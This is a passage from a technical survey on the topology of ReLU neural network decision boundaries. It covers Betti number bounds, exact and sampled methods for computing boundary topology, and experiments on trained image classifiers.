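| 5 | 24 | 32 | 240 | 272 | 301 |
| 10 | 44 | 1,024 | 261,632 | 262,656 | 991 |

The table establishes an advantage for depth at 44 neurons, but not for small networks, where the limit for one layer is higher than the number of components that folding produces.

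For d inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, Ergen and Grillo define

M = 2⌊n₁/2d⌋ · … · 2⌊n_(L−1)/2d⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the last layer has at least 4d neurons, some choice of weights gives a β0 of order at least M^d · n_L, and a βk of order at least M^k · n_L for k between 1 and d − 1. To get holes of every dimension, the construction places rings in the first two input dimensions, extends them along the third, puts hollow shells in the remaining space and continues in the same way up to d dimensions. Two hidden layers are enough to make every Betti number as large as desired, if they are wide enough.

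The upper bounds come from counting linear regions. Each region contributes at most one piece to β0 and can help fill at most one of the holes that β(d−1) counts, so both numbers are at most of order (n₁ · … · n_L)^d. For the Betti numbers between these two, Ergen and Grillo count combinations of regions, which raises the exponent to d². If the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, all these bounds are polynomial in the width. For β0, the upper and lower bounds have the same exponent for every layer except the last. The bounds for the intermediate Betti numbers are much further apart, so it remains open how many such holes an architecture can produce.

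Ergen and Grillo prove that all sufficiently small changes to a folding network's weights preserve at least the same topology inside the unit cube, so these networks are not measure-zero exceptions. But in a deep network, the changes must be very small. With ten folding layers, the rings are about 1/10,000 as thick as the square is wide, and every layer doubles the errors from earlier layers. Earlier results by Hanin and Rolnick on the number of linear regions suggest that random weights almost never produce such precise folds.

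Betti numbers also do not determine how large a network has to be. A triangle and a hundred-sided polygon both have β0 = 1 and no holes, but a network needs more neurons to reproduce the polygon exactly. *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths* (2023) therefore also makes assumptions about the data's geometry to get its bounds. If the data fill a convex shape with convex holes cut out of it, the Betti numbers give an upper limit on the widths that a four-layer ReLU network needs.

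*Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2026) measures the topology of a network's output instead of its decision boundary. Tasks such as weather forecasting and protein structure prediction have no decision boundary. Even in classification, the boundary may not reflect the topology of the data. For example, a flat plane can separate two tori that lie side by side, although each torus has loops and a cavity. Beshkov asks which Betti numbers the set of outputs can have if the inputs come from a shape without holes. A network with one hidden layer of 3d + 2 neurons and d + 1 ReLU outputs can map such a d-dimensional shape to a set that is homotopy equivalent to a d-dimensional sphere. It does this by sending the whole border of a ball to one point, as a drawstring closes a flat cloth into a bag.

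### Training on data with known holes

Guss and Salakhutdinov conjectured an exponential gap for β0 in *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology* (2018), six years before Ergen and Grillo's proof. They based the conjecture on training experiments because Bianchini and Scarselli had linked bounding each Betti number separately to unsolved problems in algebraic topology.

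Guss and Salakhutdinov generated two-dimensional data sets of 5,000 points each, drawn from discs and circles. The data sets ranged from one component with no holes to 30 components with 30 holes. They trained ReLU networks of depth one to six, with 1 to 500 neurons in the first layer and as many neurons in each later layer as the data had components. They trained each architecture from 100 random initializations and compared the Betti numbers of the trained decision region with those of the data.

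They found what they call topological phase transitions, in which training failed from every starting point when the first layer was below a certain width. For data with two components and one hole, three-layer networks failed with fewer than four neurons in the first layer. Theory partly explains this threshold. The later layers had only two neurons, so with one or two neurons in the first layer, no layer would be wider than the input and the network could not bound the region inside the hole. This argument does not rule out three neurons. In another example, no network with one hidden layer of at most 12 neurons reproduced data made of two discs and two rings, but one with 26 neurons did. Training also generally took longer on data with larger Betti numbers.

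Failed training runs are weaker evidence than a proof, because suitable weights may exist that the optimizer never finds. Guss and Salakhutdinov also proved that an architecture that cannot match the topology of the positive class must misclassify some inputs. The theorem assumes that the two classes together fill the input space, but the data sets in their experiments had gaps between the classes. In a gap, a network's positive region can have extra components or holes without causing an error. They also set the width of the later layers according to the number of components in the data, which makes the effects of depth and width harder to separate.

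### What random networks look like

Masden used the sign-sequence algorithm to compute the exact boundary topology of untrained networks. The experiment covered "shallow" architectures (k, n, 1) and "deep" architectures (k, n, n, 1) with k = 2, 3 or 4 inputs. For each architecture, Masden drew all the weights and biases of 50 networks from a standard normal distribution and computed the Betti numbers of the boundary with the point at infinity added. With that point included, β0 is one more than the number of bounded components, and β(k−1) is the total number of components. The table gives the averages with their standard errors.

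| Architecture | β(k−1) | β0 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 1) | 1.06 ± 0.059 | 1.06 ± 0.034 |
| (2, 5, 5, 1) | 1.14 ± 0.13 | 1.16 ± 0.05 |
| (2, 15, 1) | 1.04 ± 0.075 | 1.16 ± 0.052 |
| (2, 15, 15, 1) | 1.00 ± 0.10 | 1.14 ± 0.05 |
| (3, 5, 1) | 1.04 ± 0.048 | 1.02 ± 0.019 |
| (3, 5, 5, 1) | 1.52 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| (3, 15, 1) | 1.04 ± 0.040 | 1.04 ± 0.027 |
| (3, 13, 13, 1) | 1.34 ± 0.15 | 1.04 ± 0.028 |
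| (4, 5, 1) | 0.98 ± 0.020 | 1.00 ± 0.000 |
| (4, 5, 5, 1) | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| (4, 15, 1) | 1.12 ± 0.046 | 1.02 ± 0.020 |
| (4, 8, 8, 1) | 1.88 ± 0.30 | 1.04 ± 0.03 |

The most common boundary is a single unbounded sheet. An average below 1 for β(k−1) means some networks have no boundary because they assign every input to the same class. Shallow networks never had more than 3 unbounded components, while deep networks had up to 5 with two inputs, 7 with three and 12 with four.

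Bounded components are rare. Masden reports at least one in 8.1% of the shallow networks with two inputs but in only 0.05% of those with four. The second figure is probably too low. The four-input sample had 550 networks, 50 at each width from 5 to 15, and one of the networks of architecture (4, 15, 1) had a bounded component, so the figure should be at least 1 in 550, or 0.18%.

The results for deep networks with three inputs contain another inconsistency. Masden gives the Betti numbers for width 13 but the component counts for width 10. This does not look like a simple misprint, because the Betti numbers imply an average of 1.30 unbounded components, but the reported average is 1.38.

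These averages are far below what the same architectures can produce. With suitable weights, a (2, 15, 15, 1) network can fold each input into six intervals and draw six rings around each of six interior points, which gives 72 closed curves in its boundary. The 50 random networks of this architecture averaged 0.14 bounded components.

### Does depth matter more than width?

Masden concludes that width alone does not increase the topological complexity of a random network's boundary, but that width combined with depth does. The data support this only with four inputs, where the average number of components rises from 0.82 to 1.88 between widths 5 and 8. With two and three inputs, the average falls as deep networks get wider, but by less than the statistical uncertainty. Masden also acknowledges that it is unclear whether there is any trend with width.

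The evidence for an effect of depth is stronger, but the effect also depends on the number of inputs. A deep network has twice as many hidden neurons as a shallow one of the same width, so the fairest comparison is between networks with similar numbers of neurons. With three inputs, (3, 5, 5, 1) averages 1.52 components and (3, 15, 1) averages 1.04, even though the deep network has fewer neurons. With four inputs, (4, 8, 8, 1) averages 1.88 and (4, 15, 1) averages 1.12. Both differences are more than twice their standard errors. With two inputs, depth makes no clear difference. With four inputs and width 5, the deep networks have fewer components than the shallow ones.

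Masden also suggests that the results support the idea that depth matters more than width for the topology a network can easily be trained to express. The experiment cannot show this because none of the networks was trained. It also compares only networks with one or two hidden layers, each at most 15 neurons wide, so it cannot show how topology changes as more layers are added. Masden conjectures that deep networks must be wider than shallow ones before they behave like random Gaussian functions. If so, the difference between the one-layer and two-layer networks could shrink at greater widths.

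The boundary's topology also depends on how the random weights are chosen. Some common initialization schemes set all biases to zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number then multiplies F by the same number, so the boundary consists of half-lines from the origin and cannot contain a closed curve around a cluster of inputs. Masden's normally distributed biases allow such curves, and a different scale for the biases could change how often they occur.

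In a 2024 dissertation, Masden measured networks at initialization and during training and found that greater width reduced the variation in topology between networks, while greater depth increased it. This finding does not concern the average number of components or holes. It is consistent with the earlier result that most deep networks had only one unbounded component, though the maximum was 12.

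## Slices and samples for larger networks

Masden's exact results only go up to four inputs, but even a small greyscale image has several hundred pixels. For networks with that many inputs, researchers either compute the boundary exactly on a slice (a line or plane through the input space) or estimate its topology from sample points. A slice covers only a tiny part of the space, while sample points can cover more of it but may give wrong answers.

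### Exact computation on a line

Restricted to a line or a plane, a ReLU network with thousands of inputs becomes a ReLU network with one or two inputs. Every point of a plane has the form p + su + tv, where p is a fixed input, u and v are fixed directions, and s and t are numbers. Substituting this into the first layer gives affine functions of s and t, and the later layers stay the same.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, which divides the segment between two inputs Q and R into pieces on which the network is affine. If a first-layer neuron has opposite signs at Q and R, the program finds the point where the neuron is zero by interpolating between the two values, as edge subdivision does. It then sorts these points along the segment. Between two neighbouring points the layer is affine, so it maps that piece to a straight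 segment, and the program can repeat the calculation there with the next layer.

In the running example, take the segment from (−1, 0.25) to (2, 0.25). The first neuron changes sign at x = 0 and the third at x = 0.75, which gives three pieces with these endpoints:

| x | F(x, 0.25) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 4.25 |
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 |

F changes sign on the second and third pieces, with zeros at x = 0.625 and x = 1. Both points belong to the same closed curve, although on the line they look like separate pieces of the boundary. The line y = 1 misses the curve.

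A network with l layers of d neurons cuts a segment into at most (d + 1)^l pieces, by the same argument that limits the diameter of the connectivity graph. The actual number is much lower because most neurons keep the same sign along the whole segment. For three convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, segments from a black image to a test image averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. It took over an hour on large ImageNet networks because those networks have very large max-pooling layers.

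Sotoudeh and Thakur also applied ExactLine to ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. They varied the distance to an aircraft approaching head-on. ExactLine found an interval of "strong left" advice within a stretch of "weak left" that evenly spaced samples had missed. By combining many lines, they also found an area behind the aircraft where the network could advise a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left.

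### Exact computation on a plane

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, do the same for a polygon in a plane. Their program works through the layers as follows:

1. Each first-layer neuron is zero along a line in the plane. The program finds where these lines cross each other and the sides of the polygon.
2. It sorts the crossings along each line and connects neighbouring ones, which produces a graph.
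3. It finds the regions in this graph. Starting from an edge on the polygon's border, it searches for the shortest other path between the edge's two ends. The path and the edge together enclose a region. The program then continues from the path's edges, using each inner edge twice because it borders two regions.
4. In each region, it works out the affine formula for the next layer's neurons, draws their lines and repeats the procedure.

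The output neuron comes last, and its line segments form the decision boundary within the polygon. On a server with eight graphics cards, Humayun and colleagues measured these times:

| Network | Regions found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One random layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs | 132,569 | 134 seconds |
| Convolutional network that distinguishes two kinds of cat | 60,455 to 119,895 | 5 to 14 minutes |
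| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | About 1,000 | About 7 minutes |

A thousand lines can divide a plane into as many as 500,501 regions, but many of these lines cross each other outside the square that the program examined. Humayun and colleagues replaced VGG16's max-pooling layers with simpler ones, so the result is exact only for the modified network.

*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) leaves extending SplineCam efficiently to higher-dimensional slices for future work. Berzins's edge subdivision already handles up to about eight inputs, so it could in principle compute such slices for small networks.

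### What a slice can hide

A slice can misrepresent even a simple region. Consider

F(x, y, z) = ||x| − z| + |y| + ReLU(z − 3) − 0.5,

which a network with two hidden layers can compute. F has its minimum, −0.5, on two line segments that run from the origin to (3, 0, 3) and (−3, 0, 3). The region F < 0 is a thin solid around these segments, like a U with a pointed base. It is in one piece and its boundary is topologically a sphere, but different planes give different impressions:

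| Plane | Part of the region in the plane | Components |
|---|---|---|
| z = 2 | Two diamonds, around x = 2 and x = −2 | 2 |
| z = 0 | One diamond | 1 |
| z = −1 | Nothing | 0 |
| y = 0 | The whole outline of the U | 1 |

The number of components in a slice is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true number. The number of holes in a slice is just as unreliable. The octahedron |x| + |y| + |z| = 1 has β1 = 0, but the plane z = 0 cuts it in a closed curve, which has β1 = 1.

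The decision boundary can also lie outside the polygon being examined. Humayun and colleagues examined the cat classifier at different stages of training, using planes that pass through photographs from the data set. Between epochs 100 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the decision boundary completely left one of the polygons. If the network still assigns inputs to both classes, it must have a boundary elsewhere.

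Humayun and colleagues suggest that a single plane may be enough to characterize the linear regions around an input, since the average area of the regions varied little between 20 random planes through the same image. This argument does not apply to topology, because one narrow connection outside the plane can change the number of components without noticeably affecting any average.

### What a slice proves

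If a path within a slice joins two inputs without changing class, the inputs lie in the same component of the full decision region, because the path also exists in the full input space. A slice can therefore prove that two inputs are connected, but not that they are separated. If the slice contains no decision boundary, the network assigns the same class to all of the infinitely many inputs in it. A decision region that meets a line in two or more separate pieces is not convex.

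Slices also give lower bounds on the number of cells. Each linear region is convex, so it meets a plane in at most one piece. The full network therefore has at least as many regions as SplineCam finds in a slice, and the same argument applies to the flat pieces of the decision boundary.

### Persistent homology near the boundary

A finite set of points has no loops, so estimating topology requires connecting the points first. The Vietoris–Rips complex joins two points if the distance between them is at most a chosen scale, and fills in every triangle, tetrahedron and so on whose corners are all joined. Persistent homology tracks how the Betti numbers change as the scale grows. Features that last over a wide range of scales probably reflect the underlying shape, while short-lived ones are probably noise. A persistence diagram records the scales at which each feature appears and disappears.

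For example, 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are separate components below a scale of 0.52. At 0.52, neighbouring points join and form a loop. The loop lasts until the scale reaches 1.73, when triangles large enough to contain the circle's centre fill it in.

To estimate a decision boundary, the method also needs the class labels. The data of one class can have gaps or separate clusters that have nothing to do with the boundary. Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, therefore use only points near the other class. Their labelled Čech complex keeps the points of one class that have a point of the other class within a distance γ. It places a ball of radius ε around each, and joins any set of points whose balls have a point in common. This is too expensive to compute in practice, so they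 use a labelled Vietoris–Rips complex instead:

1. Join each point to the points of the other class within a chosen distance.
2. Join two points of the same class if they share a neighbour from the other class.
3. Fill in every triangle, tetrahedron and so on whose corners are all joined.

A single distance threshold works poorly if the data are dense in some places and sparse in others. The locally scaled version therefore joins points i and j of different classes if the distance between them is at most κ√(ρᵢρⱼ). Here ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its k-th nearest point of the other class, and κ is the scale parameter that grows.

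Ramamurthy and colleagues tested both versions on two-dimensional data with known boundaries. For two closed curves of different sizes, the single distance never gave β0 = 2 and β1 = 2 at the same scale. When κ was between just over 1 and just under 1.2, the locally scaled version gave both correct values. For 25 closed curves in five sizes, the single distance found the loops in five groups, each at a different scale. With local scaling, all 25 loops lasted over a similar range, and only one false loop appeared, over a very short range.

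They then trained a network for each of the 45 pairs of classes in MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, three sets of small images. To describe a network's boundary, they labelled about 1,000 test images per class with the network's own predictions. Computing β0 and β1 took less than a minute on one processor core. They added up the Betti numbers over all scales instead of choosing one scale, which gave a total of 479 for the network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 4. A feature that lasts over several scales counts several times, so that network's boundary does not necessarily have 479 components and loops. They used these totals to match trained networks to new data.

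The calculation also leaves out most of the possible Betti numbers. For inputs with 784 pixels, a boundary can have nonzero Betti numbers up to β783. If the boundary is topologically a sphere, β783 is 1 but β1 is 0.

### Choosing which points to label

Labelling points takes a lot of work when people have to do it. Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning*, reduce the number of labels needed by concentrating on points near the boundary. Their program first joins nearby unlabelled points in a graph, then gets labels for random points until it has found both classes. Next, it gets the label of the point halfway along the shortest path between two points with different labels. It keeps halving the path until a single edge remains, which must cross the boundary. The program removes this edge and repeats the process on the next path.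 Finally, it builds the locally scaled complex from the labelled points.

For N points, each point next to the boundary requires at most ⌈log₂N⌉ + 1 labels, in addition to the random ones at the start. This limit is useful only if few points lie next to the boundary. With 2,000 points, it is 12 labels for each point next to the boundary, so if there are more than 166 such points, the total limit exceeds the 2,000 labels needed to label every point.

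In a test with 2,000 points and a boundary of two closed curves, the program needed half the labels to reproduce the persistence diagram of the fully labelled data. It approached that diagram faster than random labelling did. However, Li and colleagues set the graph's distance using knowledge of the true boundary, which they would not have in practice.

They also used 1,372 measurements of real and forged banknotes, and 2,000 images each from MNIST (the digits 1 and 8) and CIFAR-10 (cars and ships). They compared diagrams by the bottleneck distance, which is the largest difference between paired features when two diagrams are matched as closely as possible. The reference diagram was the same estimate made with all the labels. When few points had labels, their method came closer to the reference than random labelling did, but the advantage shrank as more points were labelled. The experiment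 shows that fewer labels can give nearly the same estimate, but not that the estimate is correct.

Labeling a point with a trained network takes only one evaluation, and the bisection that Lei and colleagues use finds points close to the boundary. The main difficulty is the number of points needed.

### How dense the sample must be

Ramamurthy and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, the labelled Čech complex has the same homotopy type as the boundary. The number of samples needed depends on a length τ, which measures how sharply the boundary curves and how close its sheets are to each other. If r is less than τ, perpendicular segments of length r drawn on each side of every boundary point do not meet. For a circle, τ is the radius, and for two parallel sheets it is half the distance between them.

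Suppose that the two classes overlap only within a distance w of the boundary. In the version by Li and colleagues, γ must satisfy

w + γ < (3 − √8)τ ≈ 0.17τ,

and every boundary point needs a sample from each class within γ/2. For a suitable ball radius ε, the complex then has the correct homotopy type. Random samples achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ if, for each class, their total number is greater than

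[log(2N) + log(1/δ)] / m.

Here N is the number of balls of radius γ/4 needed to cover the boundary. The number m is the lowest probability, over all boundary points, that a random sample belongs to the class and lies within γ/4 of that point.

Suppose one class lies inside a circle of radius 1, the other lies outside it, and samples are spread evenly over a surrounding square of side 4. For 95% certainty, the formula requires about 45,000 samples. For a sphere of radius 1 in a ten-dimensional cube of side 4, it requires more than 10²¹. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer samples may work in practice. But the guarantee quickly becomes unusable as the number of inputs grows.

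The theorem also assumes that both classes have data near every part of the boundary. A trained network's boundary can extend far into areas without data, and samples from the data set provide no information about its topology there.

A ReLU network's boundary violates another assumption wherever it has a corner. If two sides meet at a right angle, the perpendiculars to them at a distance s from the corner meet after a length s. Since s can be arbitrarily small, τ is 0, and no choice of γ satisfies the condition, however many samples there are. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a decision boundary may not be a well-behaved manifold, and leave extending their results to such cases for future work.

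A corner does not necessarily make the estimate wrong. A dense sample of the running example's quadrilateral would still show one loop, because no two separate parts of the curve come close together. Narrow gaps are a more serious problem. The earlier function

g(x, y) = |x − 1| + |x + 1| − |x| + |y|

has a boundary of two diamonds at threshold 1.99, with a gap of 0.02 between them. At 2.01 the boundary is a single curve with a neck 0.02 wide. A sample much coarser than 0.02 cannot reliably distinguish the two cases. Even if we rounded off the corners, τ would be only about 0.01, and the theorem would require samples of both classes within 0.001 of every boundary point. An exact program has no difficulty here, because the gap is far larger than its rounding error.

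### Estimates without an exact check

Masden objects that persistent homology may be inaccurate where the boundary curves strongly, and that these are the places where a network is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements give this some support. In one set of image classifiers with ordinary training, the line from an image to an adversarial version of it typically crossed 1.36 times as many linear regions per unit length as a line in a random direction. This support is indirect, because having more regions means there are more places where the boundary could bend but doesn't show that it bends there.

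Masden's objection is a good reason to treat the estimates with caution, but exact methods are not an alternative for a full image classifier. Masden acknowledges that for larger networks, the exact algorithm can realistically compute only low-dimensional slices.

If the samples suggest that a decision region has two components, a program can use ExactLine to look for a chain of line segments between them along which the class never changes. Finding such a chain proves that the two are connected and corrects the estimate. If the program doesn't find one, they may still be connected.

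A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that compares sampled estimates of a trained network's boundary topology with exact answers. Ramamurthy and colleagues used curves with known Betti numbers, but these were boundaries in artificial data, not boundaries of trained networks.

The closest comparison is by Beshkov, who studied the set of a network's outputs instead of its decision boundary. Beshkov trained networks with three layers of 50 neurons to map 500 points on a line to curves that could cross themselves. Beshkov's method, which groups inputs that the network maps to the same point, gave results that depended only on the curves' topology, while the results from persistent homology also depended on their geometry. A similar test for decision boundaries is feasible with two to four inputs, since Masden has computed exact Betti numbers for hundreds of random networks of that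 size.

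## What the topology says about a trained model

A full image classifier has too many linear regions to list, so its exact Betti numbers can't be computed in practice. Researchers have instead tested narrower questions, such as whether two images with the same predicted class lie in the same connected piece of that class's decision region, which give partial information about β0 and β1. Accuracy and resistance to small input changes also depend on where the boundary lies, which Betti numbers do not measure.

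### Paths inside one class

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for paths between pairs of images that a network assigns to the same class. Their program first tries the straight segment between the two images. If part of it leaves the class, the program takes the midpoint and, if necessary, moves it into the class by the smallest change it can find. It then repeats the procedure on both halves.

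Fawzi and colleagues tested CaffeNet, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs, on 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. One image in each pair was an ordinary photograph. The other was a second photograph, an adversarial example made from a photograph of another class, or random noise altered until the network assigned it to the first image's class. They concluded that a path always seems to exist between the two images in all three settings. The paths had ten intermediate points on average and were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. A path with a single bend at its midpoint would be that much longer if the bend were off the straight line by 0.7% of the distance between the images.

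The adversarial pairs are evidence that adversarial examples do not occupy small pockets cut off from the rest of their class. In the network's "puma" region, for example, the search connected photographs of pumas, altered photographs of other things and altered noise. But the regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images from a class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, and mixtures of more images did so less often.

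A path between two images proves that they are connected only if every point on it belongs to their class. Fawzi and colleagues checked closely spaced points and acknowledged that this is not a formal proof, because the boundary could cross the path between two checked points. For a network made only of piecewise linear layers, ExactLine could check the whole path, because a class that has the highest score at both ends of an affine piece also has the highest score everywhere in between.

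Even exact paths would describe only the sampled images. If all 1,000 searches in a setting succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of pairs drawn in the same way are disconnected. That result would still be consistent with a second component that holds 0.1% of a class's images, or with any number of components that contain no images.

Failing to find a path between two inputs does not prove that they are disconnected. Suppose a class region is shaped like a C and the two inputs lie at its tips. The midpoint falls in the gap, the program moves it to the nearer tip, and the next midpoint that leaves the class falls in the gap again. The program never tries the path along the C. To prove that two inputs are disconnected, a program has to find a closed piece of boundary between them or finish a search of all the linear regions.

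### Loops inside one class

A connected region can still have holes, so Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether loops in a decision region can shrink to a point without leaving it. A region is simply connected if it is in one piece and every loop in it can shrink this way, which implies β1 = 0.

They took four images with the same predicted class and joined them into a loop with Fawzi and colleagues' method. Their program then tries to span the loop with a surface that stays in the class:

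1. Start with a single four-cornered patch and check the predicted class at a grid of points on it.
2. If any point belongs to another class, cut the patch into four.
3. Move each new corner that lies outside the class back into it, keeping the original loop fixed.
4. Repeat until every patch passes the grid check or is very small, with all four corners in the class. "Very small" means that the corners differ by at most half a grey level per pixel on average.

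Swaminathan and Akgün tested 1,000 loops in each of six ImageNet classifiers, and the program filled all 6,000. It also filled all 2,000 loops in two small networks trained on CIFAR-100, but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The comparison with random weights does not isolate the effect of training, because an untrained network put all 10,000 test images into one class. To get several classes, they had to subtract each class's average score, which changes the decision regions.

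Swaminathan and Akgün point out that an obstacle can keep a loop from shrinking to a point even in the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet input. A loop around a line in three-dimensional space cannot shrink to a point without crossing the line, and the same holds in any number of dimensions if the obstacle has two dimensions fewer than the space.

They also ran the program on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly left the loop around the hole unfilled when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less, so it could also miss small holes in real classifiers. When they checked two of the filled surfaces more densely, six of 8,450 points belonged to another class, all within patches that the program had accepted because of their size. The results support β1 = 0 at this resolution for loops through ordinary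 images, but the experiments did not test for enclosed cavities or higher-dimensional holes.

### Fragments in planar slices

Other pictures of trained networks show classes broken into many pieces. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) plots the decision regions of CIFAR-10 classifiers on planes that each pass through three training images. Its fragmentation score is the number of connected class regions in such a plane, averaged over 1,000 planes.

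They varied the width of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, through a parameter k, which is 64 in the standard version. In one set of experiments, they gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels. As k increased, test error fell until k = 4, rose to a peak near k = 10 and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak comes at about the width where the network can first fit most of its training data. The fragmentation score also peaked near k = 10.

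Most of the fragments at k = 10 were unnecessary for fitting the data, because wide networks fit almost all the wrong labels with fewer fragments. These extra fragments appeared in different places when training started from different random weights. Somepalli and colleagues tested whether the errors come from islands that the network has to draw around every mislabelled image. They measured how far each image lies from the edge of its region in ten random directions. Beyond k = 10, the typical distance grew even for mislabelled images, while test error fell.

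These fragments are consistent with the paths that Fawzi and colleagues found. In one of their examples, the straight segment between two images crosses four other class regions, but a slightly bent path stays in the images' class. Pieces that look separate in a plane can join outside it, so the fragmentation score is weak evidence about β0 for the whole input space. Fragmentation also depends on the choice of plane. Somepalli and colleagues found only a few large, smooth regions on planes through images with shuffled pixels.

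### Regions and data during training

For small networks, programs can work with the actual linear regions. Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, tested whether the connectivity graph reveals the decision boundary. They split the graph in two with its Fiedler vector, which gives each region a number. These numbers minimize the sum of squared differences between linked regions, subject to a weighted average of zero and a fixed weighted sum of squares. The sign of each region's number determines its group.

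With equal weights, 19% of the regions containing training data were grouped with the wrong class for a network trained on two concentric circles, and 10% for one trained on two interlocking arcs. Bosca and colleagues then set each region's weight to one plus the number of training points in it, and the groups matched the class labels in every region containing training data.

The weights affect where the split falls. If four regions in a row have equal weights, the split falls between the second and third. If the first two regions contain nine training points each and the others none, the weights are 10, 10, 1 and 1, and the split falls between the first and second.

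The calculation uses neither the labels nor the output weights, so it would split the first two regions this way even if the network assigned both to the same class. Changing the output layer moves the decision boundary but leaves the hidden neurons, and therefore the groups, unchanged. The match shows that the hidden layers had separated the two clusters of data, as they should after successful training on such data. But the test used only one network for each of two simple data sets, so it doesn't show that the method can find an unknown boundary. The graph is also approximate, because Bosca and colleagues link any two regions whose activation patterns differ in one neuron, even though such regions don't always touch.

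They also studied how a two-input regression network changed as it learned to predict the motion of an oscillator. They added the cells of its complex in random order, vertices first, then edges, then regions, and recorded the Betti numbers as each cell was added. The highest β0 is the number of vertices, and the highest β1 is the number of regions, so the reported link between Betti numbers and sudden jumps in the training loss is a link between cell counts and the loss. The number of cells generally fell during training and often changed sharply around a jump. A regression network has no decision boundary, so this experiment does not show how one develops. Masden observed a decision boundary changing directly, when a torus appeared during training.

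Gaines and Bi located 10,000 training points among the regions of a network that predicts California house prices, and did the same for the last layers of two image classifiers. The regions with data tended to have more neighbours than the others, usually more than 2d, where d is the number of inputs to the part they analysed. They were also more likely than regions in general to be unbounded in the image classifiers and bounded in the house-price network. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier concentrates its small regions between the classes, which leaves much of the data in the outer regions, while a regression network has to fit the data points themselves.

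They leave open the reason for the extra neighbours. Part of the effect could arise without training, because a random point is more likely to fall in a large region than a small one, and large regions may have more sides. Comparing the data with random points in the same area would separate this effect from the effect of training.

### What Betti numbers leave out

Suppose a network has to separate two classes in the plane, and let s = |x| + |y|. The inner class fills the diamond s ≤ 1, and the outer class fills the region s ≥ 3. The network F = s − r has a diamond-shaped boundary with β0 = β1 = 1 for every positive r.

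| r | Misclassified inputs | Distance from the boundary to the nearest data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Inner class with s between 0.5 and 1 | 0 |
| 1.01 | None | 0.007 |
| 2 | None | 0.71 |
| 100 | Outer class with s below 100 | 0 |

The networks with r = 1.01 and r = 2 have the same accuracy, but changing some inputs by less than 0.01 makes the first one misclassify them. The network with r = 100 misclassifies a large part of the outer class. These differences in robustness and accuracy do not affect the Betti numbers.

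The Betti numbers can also change without any effect on accuracy. Starting from r = 2, a second hidden layer can produce

F = s − 2 − 1,000,000 · ReLU(0.01 − |x − 1000| − |y − 1000|).

This adds an island of the inner class, about 0.016 wide, around the point (1000, 1000). The boundary now has two closed curves instead of one, so β0 and β1 both rise from 1 to 2. Test accuracy stays the same unless a test example falls on the island.

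Even the exact boundary doesn't determine a network's accuracy or confidence. The networks F and −F have the same boundary but give opposite answers everywhere. The networks F and 1000F have the same boundary and give the same answers, but with different confidence. Where F = 0.5, a sigmoid turns F into a probability of 62% and 1000F into almost 100%.

Berzins's *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* trains a network to change the shape of its boundary. The positions of the boundary's vertices depend smoothly on the weights as long as the pattern of cells stays the same, so training can improve a geometric property of the boundary. The experiment used compactness, 4πA/P², where A is the enclosed area and P is the perimeter. Compactness reaches its maximum of 1 for a circle. Over 100 training steps, the outline of a rabbit became nearly circular. Both outlines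 are single closed curves, so they have the same Betti numbers despite their different shapes.

### Generalization and robustness

These examples show that neither accuracy nor robustness can be derived from Betti numbers in general. Betti numbers could still correlate with either one among networks that people train in practice.

The best evidence linking topology to accuracy is Guss and Salakhutdinov's proof that a network unable to produce the required topology must misclassify some inputs if the two classes fill the space. A network with the right topology can still misclassify inputs if its boundary is in the wrong place. Fragmentation offers weaker evidence. Melnik and Pollack suspected that their fragmented stock-market network would generalize badly, and Somepalli and colleagues found that fragments in planar slices were most common near the peak in test error. But fragmentation can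 increase without a visible loss of accuracy, since it also had a small peak without label noise, at about k = 7, where test error showed no clear peak.

Other results are evidence against a useful correlation. If every well-trained image classifier has connected regions without unfillable loops, as the path and loop experiments suggest, then β0 and β1 are the same for all of them and cannot explain why some are more accurate. Swaminathan and Akgün also recorded how many patches each loop needed. This number varies far more than whether the program can fill the loop. Across eight points in the training of their CIFAR-100 networks, the rank correlation between the typical number of patches and test accuracy was only −0.31. They caution that these eight results are few and not independent of each other, so they do not show that the number predicts accuracy. The number also depends heavily on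 the choice of loop. In about one class in five, visiting the same four images in a different order changed whether the first patch had to be cut.

Accurate networks can also have different decision boundaries. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 several times, starting from different random weights. The networks averaged 95.3% accuracy on test images, but two of them assigned the same class to only 83.7% of the points in planes through training images.

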